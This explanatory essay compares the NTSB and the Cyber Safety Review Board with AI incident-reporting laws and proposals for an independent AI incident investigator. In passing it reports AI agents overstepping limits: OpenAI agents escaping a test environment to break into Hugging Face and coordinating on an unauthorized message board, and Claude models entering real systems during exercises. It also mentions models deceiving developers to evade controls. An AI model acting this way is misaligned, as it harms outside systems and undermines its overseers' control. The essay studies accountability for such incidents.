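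Control over the early steps of an investigation matters most, because freedom in the later steps can't make up for restrictions in the early ones. For example, a consultant who is free to publish anything still can't report on meeting minutes she has never seen.

### How the US National Transportation Safety Board works

People who want a public investigator for AI often cite the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because an accident inquiry may have to criticize the department's own regulators. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

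US law requires the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate civil aircraft accidents, whether or not the airline asks for an inquiry. The board has more discretion over road crashes and investigates only a few. Its investigators can inspect records, take custody of wreckage and issue subpoenas, which courts can enforce. Congress funds the work.

The board can't employ an expert on every aircraft, so it uses a "party system". It invites the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and others with relevant knowledge to send technical staff, who help collect and check the facts. The federal aviation regulator always takes part in aviation cases. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and may not release information about the investigation without permission. The board's staff write the analysis, but each party can propose findings and a probable cause, and the board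 puts these submissions in its public file.

After a major accident, the staff present their draft to the members at a public meeting. The members question the staff, propose amendments, and vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. A member who disagrees can publish a dissent, as Jim Burnett did after the crash of United Flight 232. Staff decide the cause of most smaller accidents without such a meeting.

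Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the US Code bars people from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The board's regulations apply this to the report that contains its conclusions, so plaintiffs can still use the investigators' factual reports, and investigators can testify about what they observed. The rule doesn't cover criminal cases. It is meant to keep the board's finding of probable cause from deciding who is liable, which gives the parties less reason to fight over the wording of that finding.

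### Criticisms of the board

A manufacturer that helps investigate a crash under the party system of the US National Transportation Safety Board may also have to defend itself in court over that crash. *Safety in the Skies*, a review of the board published about 25 years ago by the research organization RAND, warned that this conflict of interest threatened the party system in complex cases involving a lot of money. It urged the board to use outside experts with no stake in the result more often.

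Companies have also tried to influence the public account before the board finished its investigation. After a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in a crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Tesla published details and blamed the driver's inattention. The board removed Tesla from the investigation for releasing information early, though Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

The board treated Boeing similarly in 2024, while investigating how a panel called a door plug had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. After a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters, the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information but let the company remain a party. In June 2025 the board gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide its factory workers with adequate training, guidance and oversight. A manufacturer can therefore take part in an investigation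 and still have its own management named as the cause, though one case doesn't show how often parties succeed in softening a finding.

The Boeing inquiry also showed that investigators can't subpoena records that were never made. Workers had opened the door plug at the factory, but Boeing could not produce a record of the job because nobody had made one. An AI investigator with the same powers could not obtain the minutes of a launch meeting if nobody had taken notes.

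Companies can also ignore the board's recommendations, which are not binding. In 2017 the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict where drivers could use automated driving features. The other five replied, but in February 2020 the board's chairman complained that Tesla had not answered in 881 days.

The board is less independent of the government than of the companies it investigates. In May 2025 President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, who then sued. The law lets a president remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

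### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government has tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year with members from government and private companies. The board could not issue subpoenas. The department asked Congress to give it that power, but Congress did not.

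The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, was about hackers linked to China who broke into Microsoft's email service the previous summer and read senior US officials' messages. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". No AI company named a cause that broad in the eight postmortems compared earlier.

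The board also examined Microsoft's explanation of how the hackers had obtained the stolen digital key they used. In September 2023, Microsoft said in a post that the key had probably leaked through a file its software saved after a crash. By November, the company had told the board that this account was inaccurate because it had found no such file containing the key. It did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would, so for about six months customers had an explanation that Microsoft had not confirmed.

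A board without subpoena power can get results, at least from a company that cooperates. Microsoft had good reason to cooperate because it sells a great deal of software to the government, but a company with less to lose might have refused.

The board also never published a report on its first assignment, the Russian intrusion through SolarWinds software. Biden's order told it to begin there, but it reviewed a different problem instead. Because its members included people from the industry, the board also had to manage conflicts of interest. For example, a Google executive normally served as deputy chair, but another member took over that role for the Microsoft review.

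In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An executive order had created the board, so no statute gave its members fixed terms.

### What AI laws require about causes

Most AI incident laws require companies to report incidents, but few require them to explain the causes. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. New York followed in December.

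California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include a cause, so a description such as "A model escaped its sandbox on July 8 and entered another company's systems" would probably be enough.

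The definition is also narrow, since most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so lawyers could dispute whether this law required OpenAI to report the break-in.

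New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, but it requires a similarly brief description.

European rules cover causes in more detail. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to investigate serious incidents. Until it informs the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the retailer's chatbot were such a system, its engineer could not delete the old policy page on the first morning without first informing the authorities. Regulators have drafted guidance on what to report, to whom and when, but *AI Investigations* (2026), an online guide to investigating such incidents, points out that the draft doesn't explain how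 to investigate.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must submit a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. They must send an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

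The code goes furthest of these rules, but its list directs investigators to the model, the data and the safeguards, and doesn't mention deadlines, budgets or who approved a launch. A company could describe an executive's decision under "factors", but people tend to identify the kinds of causes their instructions describe, as Lundberg and colleagues found with investigation manuals.

The AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on a public one, so the exemption might not cover the whole incident. But a company that tests only unreleased models could cause the same damage and argue that it owed European regulators no report. California's law has no such general exemption, since it explicitly covers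 internal use.

### Bills in the US Congress

The federal bill closest to an incident-reporting law is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) (H.R. 9477). Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on June 25, 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. In July, LegiScan's tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), showed one sponsor, no amendments and no further action. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

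Developers of designated models would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about attempts to evade human oversight, unauthorized access to other systems, theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and several kinds of dangerous capability. They would also have to report near misses that only luck had kept from becoming serious. Each report would include any safeguard failure "or other relevant causal or contextual information" the developer knew of, and the developer would update it as they learned more.

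There is an exception for evasive behavior that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, provided that the model isn't in public use and the behavior doesn't suggest the model would act similarly if it were. The exception probably wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not an attack on another company. But OpenAI's lawyers could have argued otherwise, and they would have decided whether the exception applied before anyone outside the company knew about the incident.

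The Secretary could issue subpoenas, question people under oath and impose fines of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. These powers are for checking whether a company has complied with the Act. The Secretary could demand records that a company had left out of its report, but the bill doesn't assign anyone to determine what caused the incident.

In return for reporting, companies would get more protection than parties to an NTSB investigation do. Nobody could use a report in a civil or criminal case as evidence against the company that wrote it, and no government could use the information to regulate or penalize the company, except to enforce the Act itself or prevent a danger. The report would also be exempt from public-records requests. Plaintiffs and prosecutors could still use evidence they obtained independently. These protections would probably make reports franker, but few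 people outside the government would read them.

| Rule | Deadline for first report | What it requires on cause |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | A short description, without analysis |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | A short description |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Usually 15 days | An investigation by the provider, with limits on altering the system |
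| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days | A root cause analysis of outputs, inputs and safeguards |
| H.R. 9477, not yet law | 7 days | Any causes the developer knows or suspects |

Other federal proposals deal with causes less directly. H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would create a voluntary program and a national database of AI flaws, according to a House Science Committee summary. Another proposal, described by Mondaq, would give Defense Department staff and contractors a way to report AI incidents, including ones where a system operated outside its approved limits.

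Reuters (2026) reported that in July, days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, six House members from both parties proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to independent security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Another bill introduced that week, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt AI models. These measures might prevent or end an incident, but they would not establish why it had happened.

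Republican Senator Josh Hawley wants to make AI companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). This puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Liability would give a company a strong reason to prevent such attacks, and an equally strong reason to be careful about what it admits in its postmortem.

Congress can also investigate incidents itself. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that it should do so to evaluate "systemic failures" and write better rules. On December 2, CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing law. Congressional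 hearings are public, and lawmakers don't depend on AI companies for access to future models. But lawmakers have to win elections, and they may prefer a cause that supports a bill they have already written.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, proposed a federal investigator in a September 2026 *Guardian* article. They wrote that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes much of the article.

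The proposed investigator could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR, the organization that studied the attack. To protect companies, it could open an inquiry only after clearly defined events and could investigate only the incident itself. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company didn't face several investigations at once.

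| Part of the inquiry | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Institute for Law & AI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts it | Law requires it for air accidents; the board chooses most others | Federal officials | The agency, after defined triggers |
| Sets the scope | The board | The board, once officials chose the incident | The agency, limited to the incident |
| Obtains evidence | By subpoena if necessary | By consent | By compulsion if necessary |
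| Pays | Congress | Homeland Security | The federal government |
| Edits | Staff and members | Members | The agency, with protection for some confidential information |
| Publishes | The board | Homeland Security | The agency |

The rule limiting an investigation to the incident could be used to exclude important causes. OpenAI's staff first saw an agent using the unauthorized message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack, and a company could argue that this was a separate event. A strict version of the rule would have hindered the Columbia board, which traced the shuttle's loss to decisions made decades earlier. A workable law would have to define an incident by what contributed to it rather than by dates.

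The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants mandatory incident reporting as well as investigations. Investigations depend on reporting, because an investigator who learns only of the incidents companies choose to announce can't investigate the rest.

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in how nine American industries, including nuclear power, pharmaceuticals, dams and healthcare, report incidents. They found that a reporting system can aim to help people learn from failures or to hold companies accountable, but rarely does both. A worker won't report her own mistake to an agency that might fine her for it. Regulators may also prefer not to hear about incidents that make their oversight look bad.

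Aviation separates regulation from incident reporting and investigation. The federal aviation regulator has pilots and others send voluntary safety reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can keep their names confidential. The NTSB has no regulatory authority either. According to Wei and Heim, this makes companies more willing to take part in its investigations, which also give them access to what the other parties know.

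Evidence from the nine industries suggests that an AI investigator should be separate from the agency that enforces AI law. But the researchers chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so their study can't measure how often such systems fail or disappear. It also excluded attacks on AI systems and the protection of whistleblowers.

They draw another lesson from pesticides. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centers and state governments each see part of the harm, so many bodies collect reports and share them. Knowledge about AI failures is similarly scattered. H.R. 9477 would impose duties only on the developers of designated models, so an official relying on it would hear from the retailer's model provider but not from the retailer, which has the logs and the outdated page.

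The organizational psychologist Carl Macrae argued for learning from air crash investigators (nicknamed "tin kickers" because they sift through wreckage) in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (2021). His examples are a biased diagnostic system, which could affect the care of many patients, and a hidden weakness in a self-driving car's perception, which could regularly endanger people on the road. Both resemble a defect in a type of aircraft, where one thorough investigation can protect everyone who flies in it.

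The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an aircraft type stays in service for decades, while AI companies replace models within months. Air accidents are also harder to hide than AI incidents. When agents attacked Hugging Face, only OpenAI could tell at first that they were its own.

METR published its own proposal on July 28, a day before it agreed on questions with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that companies track incidents and have independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. METR wanted these investigations to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the company's planned fixes would address the root causes. The agreement with OpenAI covered neither question. METR is experienced and had just explained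 publicly why these questions mattered, so their absence is good evidence of how little an invited investigator can insist on.

METR's list is mostly about the model. METR wants investigators to interview staff, but the questions reported by The Decoder cover the agent's motives, its training and the safeguards around it, not the company's schedule or who ignored a warning. This focus reflects what METR knows best. A public investigator that followed METR's list would probably explain an agent's behavior in great detail but reveal much less about management.

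### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR has since reached a broader agreement with Anthropic, announced in September, that covers the four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but both sides must agree to extend the inquiry beyond the initial eight weeks.

METR's inquiry could usefully examine the company as well as the models. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. METR could ask why, and whether anyone had suggested such a test. Anthropic's published explanation emphasizes the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. METR will have to decide how much weight to give the decisions behind the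 tests.

Without an extension, an agreement signed in September would have expired by the end of November. A list of updates from METR through November 5 includes no report on the incidents. The list also omits METR's Hugging Face report, so a report on the incidents could have been published without being listed.

Two other METR reports on Anthropic, which assess risk rather than investigate incidents, show how much editing rights can vary. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

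A few weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on much closer access. According to the assessment, Anthropic did not object to its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers don't necessarily learn more when an investigator gets better access, because the company may also want to redact more.

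Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team "employee-like access" and sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. The rule on shares is a sensible financial safeguard, but Anthropic, the company being evaluated, also wrote the definition of independence and chose who met it.

### Trade secrets

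Companies object that a public inquiry would expose valuable information. Anthropic said its redactions in the October assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some details could also help attackers, such as exactly how an agent escaped from its sandbox.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues against relying on judgments that outsiders can't examine. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote it in a personal capacity, was one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. She thinks the science of these risks is too young for an auditor simply to check a company's claims against settled standards. METR's assessment supports her point, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and other experts might have reached different conclusions if they had been able to see it.

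The NTSB can publish a company's trade secret when public safety requires it, normally after notifying the company and letting it comment. The NTSB makes the final decision, whereas under METR's arrangements, a company with redaction rights decides what counts as confidential.

Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold some causes of an incident than others. A description of a reward signal might help a competitor build a better model, but the name of the team that approved restarting a test wouldn't, though a company may be just as eager to keep it private. An investigator could therefore accept redactions about training methods but insist on publishing what managers knew.

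### Scarce expertise

Few people know enough about frontier models to investigate them, and most of those work for the companies that build them. Three people carried out the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR, which investigated the attack, had published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, less than two weeks before agents running on that model joined it. There's no sign that the earlier evaluation influenced the report, but Congress separated the NTSB from the transportation regulators to avoid that kind of overlap.

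Funding is less of an obstacle to independent investigation than it was. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to investigate incidents. However, donors can change their priorities, and nonprofits can't issue subpoenas, however well funded they are.

The party system offers a partial solution, since investigators could borrow engineers from the company involved. It works in aviation partly because the parties check one another. The pilots' union, for example, has an incentive to challenge a manufacturer that blames the crew. An AI inquiry would also need parties with opposing interests. Hugging Face could have sent its own engineers to question OpenAI's account, and the retailer could question its model provider's account. Competing AI companies have the most relevant skills, but they also have the most to gain from a finding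 that embarrasses their rival.

### Legal protection and accountability

Keeping reports out of court may let a company escape the consequences of what it admits. Victims would have to prove for themselves what an investigator had already established, and most can't afford to. After the Hugging Face attack, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI for breaking California's computer-access law. The group asked for a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

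If reports have no protection from use in lawsuits, though, investigators may put little in writing that victims could use. Lawyers for companies hit by cyberattacks often stop investigators from writing a report. METR's report on OpenAI has no equivalent of section 1154(b), so a plaintiff may try to use it. This could be one reason OpenAI kept its staff's decisions out of scope, although nobody has published evidence of that.

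The NTSB's rule is a better compromise than the one in H.R. 9477. It protects the board's conclusions but leaves the facts available to victims, and the public can read both. H.R. 9477 would keep the whole report from courts, regulators and the public. People harmed by a company's reckless decision might never learn about it, even if the company had described it in full to the Secretary of Commerce.

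### Slow reports in a fast field

The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash and about 17 months to report on the Boeing door plug failure. At that pace, an AI company would have replaced its model several times before the investigator finished. Anthropic, for example, had tested models newer than Mythos 5 within about two months of disclosing its incidents.

Investigators can publish some findings before an investigation ends. A month after the Boeing accident, a preliminary report showed that four bolts had been missing from the door plug, the fact airlines most urgently needed to know. The finding about Boeing's management came later. METR similarly estimates in its proposal that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

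A company's management changes more slowly than its models. If a company has no rule about who may stop a dangerous test, it will probably still lack one when it tests its next model, so a finding about this could be useful even after 17 months. Preserving evidence is more urgent. OpenAI's staff erased the agents' first message board while rebuilding a service, and no later inquiry could recover anything that had existed only there. A law could require companies to preserve models, logs and messages as soon as they discover an incident, even if nobody examines them for months.

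### Dependence on goodwill

METR has been able to investigate because companies have given it access, and they could stop doing so. For now, public pressure makes it hard for them to refuse. OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry while the attack on Hugging Face was international news, and Anthropic followed within weeks. A company whose agents damaged a small, little-known business would face much less pressure.

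Even the Senate has had to rely on voluntary cooperation. A subcommittee invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a September hearing on attacks by AI agents, but he declined, according to Hawley, the chairman. METR's president testified.

Legal powers would reduce this dependence on companies' cooperation but not end it. Engineers questioned under oath can still answer as narrowly as possible, and an investigator who doesn't know that a message board exists won't ask about it. Companies give the NTSB more than the minimum partly because taking part has benefits, such as early access to the facts and a chance to argue for their own explanation. The NTSB can also take that access away, as it did with Tesla and Boeing. METR can't make a comparable threat, because a company that sends an invited investigator home still has all the evidence.
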